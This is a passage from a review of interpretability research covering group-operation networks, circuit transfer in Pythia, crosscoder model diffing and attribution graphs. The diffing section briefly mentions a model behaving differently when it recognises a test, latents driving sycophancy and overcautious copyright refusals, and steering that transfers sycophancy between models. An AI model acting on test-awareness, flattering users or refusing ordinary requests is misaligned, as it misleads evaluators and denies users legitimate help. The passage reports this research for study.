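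They then compared networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four random seeds each. All the networks seemed to use the representation method, but they did not all use the same representations. The paper counts this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong version. Among 50 networks trained on S5 with different seeds, most used the sign and standard representations, but some used others or more than two. The networks consistently learned the sign representation first, while the order of the rest varied. They often learned representations with larger matrices than they needed, so simplicity did not determine which ones they learned either.

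Mathematicians can list every basic representation of a group in advance, so for this task the periodic table from *Zoom In* exists. A researcher only has to find out which representations a new network uses. Chughtai and colleagues did this partly by comparing the network's scores with the traces, which doesn't require looking inside the network. But they concluded that studying one network is not enough to understand how others perform the same task.

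### The same networks, explained differently

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on S5 and on S6, the rearrangements of six objects, and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found neurons that respond to cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 5. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of multiplying signs.

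Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two rearrangements, one after the other, move an object from place 1 to place 5. This happens only if the place where the first rearrangement puts the object is the place from which the second one sends an object to place 5. The neuron can compare the two places by adding numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the first rearrangement moves the object here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
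| Value if the second sends the object here to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If both places are 2, the values add up to zero and the neuron stays inactive. If the object goes to place 2 but the second rearrangement sends place 4 to place 5, the values add up to 4 and the neuron fires. A negative total also leaves the neuron inactive, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. If either neuron fires, the object doesn't end up in place 5. The 25 combinations of starting and final place together identify every element of S5. Other neurons do the same with other kinds of coset.

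Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that did not respond to cosets left accuracy unchanged. The team also predicted that the networks would work better if neurons fired on negative totals as well as positive ones, because one neuron could then replace two. The error fell when they made that change.

Two teams studied networks of the same design on the same task and described different algorithms. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits an algorithm based on cosets equally well. For example, if a network scores each candidate by how many cosets the candidate shares with the right answer, the scores correlate with the traces. They could not replicate the rest of the evidence.

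### Corners of a solid

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. The easiest example to picture is the rearrangements of four objects. Each one corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron, which rearranges its four corners, and the matrices of the representation describe these movements. All the rearrangements that send a given corner to the same place form a coset. A neuron that tracks only where one corner goes will therefore look like part of a representation to one team and like a coset detector to another.

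For S5, the standard representation moves five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. A full circuit needs at least one neuron for each pair of points, or 25. Another representation also uses 4 × 4 matrices, but its smallest set has ten points, so a full circuit needs at least 100 neurons. This would explain why networks learn the standard representation much more often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Across all the representations of S5, the smaller the smallest set of points, the more often networks learned the representation. A better account of the mechanism therefore made it look less arbitrary which representations networks learn, although it still shows only which ones are more likely.

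Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each network. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from it. Of 100 networks trained on S5, 45 had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%, while about half had no guarantee at all. Proofs based on the coset account alone gave no guarantee for any network, though Wu and colleagues say their method of constructing those proofs may have been too pessimistic.

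In many of the failed cases, Wu and colleagues found that the network really did differ from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. All 100 networks had the properties that both earlier teams reported, so those properties can't be used to tell which networks the new explanation fits. Interventions like those of Stander and colleagues might not help either, because when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network to which the coset account can't apply, the effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments.

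### A more abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one work out a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be on the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

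Each list is a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors that give such lists, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the modulus-7 example, the numbers with positive scores form one such set at each frequency: 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1; 2, 5 and 6 at frequency 2; and 0, 2 and 4 at frequency 3. Only 2 is in all three sets.

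The abstract algorithm uses a small number of frequencies and adds up the outputs of neurons that respond to approximate cosets containing the answer. It doesn't specify how the neurons compute which of these sets contain the answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons respond this way if their inputs are simple waves and their output weights match. The description is therefore hard to refute for a network with such neurons, so the informative tests are whether a network's neurons really are waves and how many frequencies it uses.

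Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. With m frequencies chosen at random and a modulus of n, every wrong answer scores more than δm below the right one, with probability at least ρ, if

> m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 and eight for a modulus of 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve across moduli of very different sizes.

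The number of frequencies grows sublinearly with the size of the problem, which is different from the size of the network, and McCracken and colleagues do not know how many neurons each frequency needs. This sublinear growth also depends on the network's design. A network with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learns about n/2 frequencies for a modulus of n, or 29 when n is 59. Adding another layer or a learned embedding reduces this to a handful, and the researchers can't explain why.

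The wave description was tested on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, under many training settings. In the MLPs, replacing every neuron with a sum of simple waves in the two inputs, a and b, kept accuracy at 100%. In the transformers, this worked well only in the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in the sum a + b. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, as expected if they approximate the Chinese remainder theorem.

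McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. Their experiments cover only modular addition. For rearrangements, they rely on the account by Stander and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues found incomplete.

### Whether the Clock exists

Later that year, members of the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) made a stronger claim about the Clock and the Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that networks with ordinary and fixed attention use the same algorithm, and that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not occur naturally.

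They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape that the 3,481 possible inputs form in each group's activations. If the neurons keep the positions of the two numbers separate, the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each number. If they add the two positions, as the Pizza does, the torus flattens into a disc. A Clock would already have a circle at this stage, with one position for each possible sum.

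Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the group of neurons the team examined, and the neurons' activity formed a disc. The Clock network's neurons were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza. Across hundreds of new networks, those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention had very similar distributions of neurons. An MLP that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus instead. The team counts this as the same general solution, because a disc is a flattened torus and all the networks end up with roughly a circle of answers.

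Their own measurements still show a difference between the two kinds of attention. The two sets of networks were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetry, compared with 1.35 for the most dissimilar designs. On distance irrelevance, the corresponding figures were 0.21 and 1.25. Neither measure could classify every network correctly. A few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also respond directly to the sum a + b, as the Clock requires. The evidence fits a difference of degree better than either two separate algorithms or no difference at all. Since the two 2025 papers share most of their authors, the second is not an independent check of the first.

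Mathematics may explain why networks keep arriving at circles. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that a network's embeddings will lie along a closed helix if it has properly learned that the order and grouping of the numbers do not matter in modular addition.

### What the abstract description leaves out

Two networks can count as the same or different depending on how detailed the description is, and a description that covers more networks gives less information about each.

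| Description | Networks it covers | What it predicts about a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | One | Every output |
| Pizza | Those that average the two points | Weak scores from a circle when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of it |
| Approximate cosets | All the designs tested on modular addition | Wave-like neurons and, in most designs, a small number of frequencies |
| Cosets or approximate cosets for any group | All group operations, if the conjecture holds | Neurons that respond to sets of related elements |

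The abstract algorithm leaves out details needed to predict where a network will fail. When Zhong and colleagues left each network only one circle, the Pizza got every sum wrong for certain gaps between the two numbers, while the Clock's accuracy did not depend on the gap. Both networks fit the abstract algorithm, so a researcher who knew only that a network used approximate cosets could not have predicted which sums it would get wrong.

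Researchers therefore have to repeat some of the work for each network, but here it takes very little time because a Fourier transform finds each neuron's main frequency automatically. In the effort formula, weak universality replaces most of the learning effort for a new network with a small matching effort.

However, working out the mechanism the first time took considerable effort. Between 2023 and 2025, seven papers proposed or revised explanations of these networks, most of which have a single hidden layer. Wu and colleagues could not account for about half of their networks.

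### How much carries over to language models

These tasks are about as easy to interpret as any could be, because researchers can test every input and mathematicians have already worked out the likely building blocks. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, and nobody has a list of the representations it could be using. Researchers have disagreed for years about a network with 128 neurons, so they should expect more difficulty with a language model.

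In one respect, though, the toy tasks probably exaggerate how much networks differ. With a prime modulus, every frequency is equally good, because renumbering the inputs turns any frequency into any other. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequencies a network learns. Ordinary text lacks this symmetry because it uses round numbers more often, and Fu and colleagues found that every language model they examined represented numbers with the same waves. Language models may therefore share details that vary by chance among toy networks.

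This can't fully explain the variety in the toy networks, because the representations of S5 are not interchangeable and networks trained on it still learned different ones.

Results from toy models are more useful for suggesting what to look for than for predicting what a model does. A researcher who knows the Clock algorithm would look for circles in a language model. Llama-3.1-8B does represent the twelve months in a circle, but it adds months using its mechanism for ordinary base-ten addition.

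## Carrying an explanation to a larger or newer model

Developers keep training their language models and eventually replace them with larger ones. An explanation of the old model saves work on the new one only if it is still correct and checking it takes less effort than starting again.

### The same steps, with more heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced the circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved 154 snapshots of each model over 300 billion tokens of training text, so researchers can see how a circuit changes. Two of the tasks were the John-and-Mary names task and the greater-than task. The others were choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier and matching a verb to its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet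 are".

For each snapshot, they scored the connections between components with EAP-IG, the attribution method that Li and Subramani later used. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from an altered prompt.

Most models learned a given task after training on about the same amount of text, whatever their size. The attention heads that the tasks depend on also emerged at similar points in training, with induction heads appearing after about 2 billion tokens and Name Mover Heads after 2 to 8 billion.

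After that, individual heads kept changing roles. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which makes the next item in a sequence more likely (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that role just as another head took it up. The model's performance stayed about the same.

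To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the names circuit at the end of Pythia-160M's training. It has three steps: detecting the repeated name, passing that signal on, and producing the answer. They then measured each step in other snapshots and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters:

> share = effect of the heads of the known types / effect of all heads that could contribute to the step

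The shares stayed roughly level, whereas a step's share would have fallen if unfamiliar heads had taken it over. They were above 70% for the last step and mostly above 50% for the others, which still leaves a good deal unexplained. The test for the first step was also fairly loose, because a head could qualify with an above-average score for either induction or detecting duplicates. Some details differed too, since the larger models used duplicate-token heads and Pythia-160M did not.

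The three-step account therefore carried over to a model 17 times as large, but a list of the heads involved could become outdated within a single training run. Tigges and colleagues tested this only on the names task.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of circuit components was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for the name and verb tasks, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. Tigges and colleagues report that larger models use more heads of the same kind, rather than more specialised heads.

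These correlations show that bigger models tend to have bigger circuits, but not how fast circuits grow with model size. They are also rough, because Tigges and colleagues averaged circuit size over all snapshots, including early ones in which the model could not yet do the task, and the results for the names task include the 70-million-parameter model, which never learned it.

Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads and Pythia-1.4B has 384. If a circuit used the same share of heads in both, it would have 2.7 times as many heads in the larger model, which has about nine times as many parameters.

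When a larger model uses the same algorithm as a smaller one, the learning term in the effort formula drops to zero, but the matching term rises. Suppose the names circuit has four types of head that each take 10 hours to understand, and testing one head against the known types takes a minute. Pythia-160M would take 40 hours of learning and 2.4 hours of testing. Pythia-1.4B would take no further learning but 6.4 hours of testing, because researchers have to test every head to find the ones that matter. Reusing the explanation saves a lot of time on one circuit, but testing time grows with the model, and researchers would have to repeat the tests for every circuit and every new model.

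### What a claim of transfer has to specify

"The same circuit" can mean several things. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which a finding about one model could hold for another. The last column of the table compares them with the results from Pythia.

| What is the same | Example of a claim | Evidence from Pythia |
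|---|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that copy the right name | Held from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Development | The heads appear after the same amount of training | Held approximately |
| Position | The heads are at the same depth | Varied between training runs, and more between sizes |
| Relation | The heads receive signals from the same other types of head | Mostly held for the names task |
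| Configuration | The heads occupy the same region of weight space | Not tested in either study |

The evidence on position comes from Trott's own experiment, which looked for heads that attend to the previous token. Induction depends on such heads. Trott used nine training runs with different random seeds for each of four Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In nearly all the runs, strong attention to the previous token emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. Larger models developed this attention somewhat earlier and more strongly.

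This is a favourable test, because looking at the previous word is among the simplest and most useful things a language model can do. Even so, the heads' positions varied, so researchers would have to search for them again in each new model. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which does not establish what they do with the information.

### Attention design and circuit size

Tigges and colleagues did not trace circuits in Pythia's two largest models because it would have taken too much computation. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues had tried circuit analysis on a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, using multiple-choice questions. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, describes their evidence as mixed. The standard techniques still worked, but the researchers only partly understood the components they found. Locating a circuit is only useful for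 matching if researchers can also tell what its parts do.

Venkatesh's own experiments suggest that circuit size depends more on the type of attention a model uses than on its number of parameters. In ordinary attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values (the information the head copies). In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. For example, each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads but only four sets of keys and values.

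Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped attention. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to cut performance on each task by 80%. The facts tested were limited to those that all three models in the family could recall.

| Model | Names | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
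| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 (could not do the task) | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two families differ sharply, and neither shows a steady rise with size. This doesn't contradict Tigges and colleagues, who counted the components needed to preserve a behaviour, because a circuit with 50 heads can still fail when it loses one.

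But six models are a small sample, and the two families also differ in their training data, their training methods and how they split text into tokens. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without sharing. Some of the counts are also unstable. Pythia-6.9B's count was 4 instead of 93 on the facts it knew individually. Venkatesh's table gives one removal for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the text gives eight.

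The removals may not be comparable either. Venkatesh explains that disabling a shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B, each removal would affect seven heads, so part of the apparent concentration could come from removing more of the model at once.

The results for the two larger Qwen models have a more serious problem. The decisive head was in the first layer for both names and facts, and removing it may damage whatever the model is doing, much like removing the shared components that Li and Subramani found. Venkatesh checked that removing heads from other layers did no comparable damage, but didn't report how removing the first-layer heads affected unrelated tasks. Without that comparison, the results show where the models are fragile, but not necessarily where they look up a fact or choose a name.

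The finding would be good news if it held up, because most leading models, according to Venkatesh, already share keys and values in this or a similar way. But it concerns only the number of heads, and the heads a researcher has to understand may not be the ones whose removal does the most damage.

### Studying only what changed

Researchers could avoid much of the matching by finding the differences between two models directly. They call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. The usual method is to train one dictionary on both models and study only the latents specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, mention that Anthropic used diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model developed behaviour during training that depends on recognising a test.

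The dictionary is a crosscoder like those that span several layers, except that each latent has one output direction for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used one to compare Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chatbot. To sort the latents, they compared the lengths of the two directions:

> Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

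Here d_chat and d_base are the latent's directions in the chat model and the original, or base, model. If both have the same length, Δ is 0.5. If d_base has zero length, Δ is 1 and the latent seems to exist only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues counted latents with a Δ of at least 0.9 as chat-only.

### Latents that only looked exclusive

The original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of them were artefacts of its training. As in the version for several layers, the penalty on each latent is its activation times the summed length of its directions. If a concept is weaker in the base model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the base direction to zero, though this makes the reconstruction error somewhat larger. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

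The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. Suppose one latent represents a concept in both models, with an activation of 3 and a direction of length 1 in each. The penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. If the chat model and the base model each have a separate latent for the concept, with the same activation and length, the penalty is 3 × 1 + 3 × 1, which is also 6. The crosscoder can therefore represent a shared concept as two latents, each exclusive to one model.

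To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only latent and looked for the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

> β_base = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β · f(x) · d_chat − h_base(x)‖²
>
> ν = β_base / β_chat

In these formulas, f(x) is the latent's activation on text x, h_base(x) is the base model's activation, and β_chat comes from the same calculation on the chat model. A ν near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, while a ν near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. They also applied the test separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A concept lost to shrinkage shows up in the missed part, and a decoupled concept shows up in the reconstruction.

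They then trained a crosscoder that replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents, an average of 100 at a time. Shortening a direction no longer helps, and representing one concept with two latents uses two of the 100 places.

| Latents, out of 73,728 | With the penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only, but with ν above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |
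| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Many of the remaining chat-only latents were interpretable. They responded, for example, to requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's feelings. About 40% of them were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

If every latent took equally long to study, studying 134 instead of 73,728 would cut the work 550-fold. But the 134 don't cover everything that changed. Minder and colleagues added selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the unaltered chat model. Adding 1,588 latents, the upper half of a ranking by Δ, halved the gap near the start of a response. That is about 12 times as many latents as the 134 that met the cutoff.

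Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response and 59% over whole responses, where the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A researcher who studied every latent would therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

A model can also change without gaining any exclusive latents. Minder and colleagues compared one small model before and after medical training, and another before and after extra training on reasoning. Using BatchTopK, they found no latents above the cutoff in either case. These models may mostly use existing features in new situations, and the method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text.

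BatchTopK may also be biased towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so training favours it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, they got more chat-only latents, but the extra ones were affected by decoupling.

### Comparing models from different developers

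A base model and its chat version start from the same weights, so one would expect them to share most of their features. Jiralerspong and Bricken applied crosscoders to models with different architectures, comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further.

One way to counter the bias towards shared latents is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved latent can't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training doesn't push it to represent a concept both models share. In an artificial test with known concepts, this method recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false alarms.

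Some of the differences the researchers found were important. Qwen had an exclusive latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and reversing it made the model give a more truthful answer instead of refusing. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS-20B had one that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference the researchers had not known about beforehand. Strengthening that latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

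Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared latents most similar to it, and used those latents to build a corresponding direction for Qwen. This direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. Researchers can therefore carry over a way of changing a model's behaviour as well as a label.

However, most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen, followed by further tests. The results also varied with the random seed. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs with the main settings, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two. "Exclusive" refers to how a model represents a concept, not whether it has the concept, so Llama can know about the Party's positions without a matching direction for them.

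This method can't measure how much two models differ, because the researchers decide in advance how many latents to reserve. They reserved 5% in the main comparisons. With 1% and 3%, they still found the two main political latents but missed some more specific ones, such as those for particular Chinese positions on Taiwan or Hong Kong. The number of latents left to study therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice, and it gives little evidence of how effort would grow with model size.

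### Tasks that small models cannot do

Diffing saves the most work when two models share nearly everything, but a much larger model may not share that much with its predecessor. In the quantization model of Michaud, Liu and colleagues, a network with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many skills, so nine-tenths of the larger network's skills would be new. If each skill needed its own explanation, a complete explanation of the smaller network would save at most a tenth of the work. Tigges and colleagues think their results support the quantization model, because networks of different sizes trained on the same text learned the common tasks at similar times.

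The transfer experiments provide little evidence about those new skills. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could learn, and all but the weakest Pythia model ended up about equally good at them. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends. The diffing studies compared models of similar size; the most unequal pair had 20 billion and 8 billion parameters.

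A new ability might reuse old parts, as Llama's calendar arithmetic reuses ordinary addition. If it doesn't, researchers would have no earlier explanation to match it to and would have to work one out from scratch.

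## Grouping features and circuits into higher-level descriptions

Researchers can try to summarise many parts of a new ability at once, even when it matches no earlier explanation. Anthropic's attribution graphs illustrate how researchers reduce thousands of parts to a handful, and what information they lose by doing so.

### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph for one prompt at a time, using the version of the model in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP blocks. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. An arrow from node s to node t has the weight

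> A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activation adds to the input of t. With attention fixed, the input to a latent is simply the sum of the arrows that point to it.

Only about a hundred latents are active at each token, but even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning starts by estimating how much each node matters to the answer. The researchers ignore the signs of the arrows and rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. Suppose a latent for Texas receives 6 from "Dallas", 3 from "state" and −1 from an error node (the numbers are invented). The shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the Texas latent supplies half of the input to the answer "Austin", then "Dallas" supplies 30% of that input by this route. A node's total influence is the sum over all routes:

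> B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here A is the table of rescaled arrows, A² covers routes of two steps, A³ routes of three, and I is the identity matrix.

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then drop the weakest arrows between them. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the arrows. They measure the cost with a completeness score, the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes the graph explains. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the trade-off looks like this:

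| Influence kept when pruning | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, then, 30% of the input comes from error nodes or from nodes that the pruning removed.

A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only the influence that passes through explained nodes all the way from the prompt to the answer. It is lower than completeness because gaps compound along a path. If explained nodes supply 80% of the input at each of three steps, only about 51% of the influence passes through explained nodes at every step. One example graph for Anthropic's 18-layer model has a completeness of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61.

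### Supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group nodes by hand into "supernodes". One of their prompts asks for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. For this prompt, it matters only that the word begins with D, and all three promote the same later latents, so one supernode can represent them. This grouping discards their differences, which might matter on another prompt.

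Some latents in a box mostly do something other than what the box's label describes. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the researchers' box for Jordan includes a latent that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name. Their diagrams also leave out necessary but dull parts, such as latents that mark a prompt as a maths problem. For that reason, they chose not to measure how well the simplified diagrams account for the model's behaviour. The scores above are for the pruned graphs, not the diagrams that most readers see.

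Anthropic's best-known example of two-step reasoning is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To complete it, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) repeats the example on Gemma 2 2B, which gives "Austin" a probability of 30%. After a first pruning by influence, the graph still contains 1,182 latents. A public, hand-labelled version groups 21 of them into five supernodes, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. This explanation is easy to follow, but by the replacement score, the stricter measure, it covers less than a third of what connects the prompt to the answer.

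That is also one of the prompts that worked. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website that summarises research on Anthropic's methods, only about 25% of prompts yielded a satisfying account. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph.

Each graph covers a single prompt, and the groups don't carry over easily to the next one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no latent that was active on all twelve. The latents also became less general as the dictionary grew, which is the feature splitting described earlier. A group labelled "say 'during'" would therefore have different members on different prompts, and somebody would have to choose them again each time.

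### Letting a program do the grouping

Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step by clustering latents with similar output directions or similar connections, but no method they tried covered all the groupings they needed. Birardi and Paulo instead run each latent on four or five extra prompts and group latents by how they respond.

One latent in the Dallas graph shows why the extra prompts help. On the original prompt, it is most active on "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On the other prompts, it is most active on "is", "the" or "as", whichever comes just before "capital", so it evidently promotes the word "capital". Fixed rules assign each latent one of four roles: detecting one word, detecting a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relationship, or promoting a word. Latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

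On the Dallas prompt, the program put 458 latents into eight supernodes: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, and one each for saying "capital", "Texas" and "Austin". Completeness rose to 0.83 and the replacement score to 0.53. But the program used 22 times as many latents as the hand-labelled version, and using more latents would by itself raise both scores. It also left out 724 latents, or 61% of the graph.

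Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by swapping entities. For example, when they suppressed the Indiana supernodes and amplified the Minnesota ones, the model's answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. As a control, they did the same with random latents from the same layers.

| What the model has to name | Pairs tested | Success with supernodes | Success with random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
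| The capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| The author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| The founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| The first name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Choosing the most influential latents regardless of their meaning also did worse in all four cases, so the labels capture something real. The success rates are inflated, though, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo counted the best of seven combinations of supernodes and searched for a strength that worked. They ran the same search for the controls.

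The program did about as well as a person on the one graph where a comparison was possible. With Dallas as the target and each of the 49 other states as a starting point, the program's groups succeeded 40 times, the hand-made groups 38 times and random latents never. The comparison is only partial, because the program supplied the groups for the starting state in both cases.

Running the pipeline takes 14 to 24 minutes on one graphics processor, and no human time. For now it covers one small model and one type of question, in English. Birardi and Paulo adjusted its thresholds on trial circuits and did not test how much changing the thresholds would affect the results.

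*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) proposes building several levels at once. A program repeatedly merges closely connected nodes into larger groups, then searches the hierarchy from the top down. Uddin and colleagues report circuits of 49 to 347 nodes that preserve 91% of behaviour on modular arithmetic, and results for models of up to 70 billion parameters. These claims need independent confirmation. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is partly circular, that the method omits attention heads, and that circuits of several hundred nodes may be too large for people to interpret. The search time also grows as n² log n, where n is the number of nodes, so ten times as many nodes would need more than a hundred times the computation. Because the program forms groups from connections alone, someone still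 has to work out what each group does.

### Testing a high-level account

A high-level model of a network can be easy to read but wrong. Causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger and colleagues formalised in 2025, gives a way to test it. The model is valid if swapping one of its variables has the same effect as swapping the activations that variable stands for.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher believes that it adds the first two before it adds the third:

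> S = a + b
>
> answer = S + c

The researcher has also found some activations that seem to hold S. On the problem 2 + 3 + 4, S is 5 and the answer is 9. On 6 + 1 + 8, S is 7. If the high-level model is right, putting the second S into the first problem should give 7 + 4 = 11. The researcher now makes the same swap in the network, by copying the activations from the second run into the first. This is called an interchange intervention, and the result depends on what the activations really hold:

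| Content of the copied activations | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| The first number only | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| The second number only | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| The total | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Only the first row agrees with the prediction. The researcher repeats the test on many pairs of problems and computes

> interchange accuracy = swaps that give the predicted answer / all swaps

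If 90 of 100 swaps give the predicted answer, the accuracy is 90%. The two problems in each pair should have different values of S. If the second problem were 4 + 1 + 8, its S would also be 5, so the predicted answer would still be 9, and the swap would count as a success even if the activations had no effect.

Feucht and colleagues ran tests of this kind when they swapped starting months and totals in Llama-3.1-8B. A high score on such a test justifies leaving out a lot of detail, because anyone who wants to predict the effect of changing S can then ignore how the network computes it.

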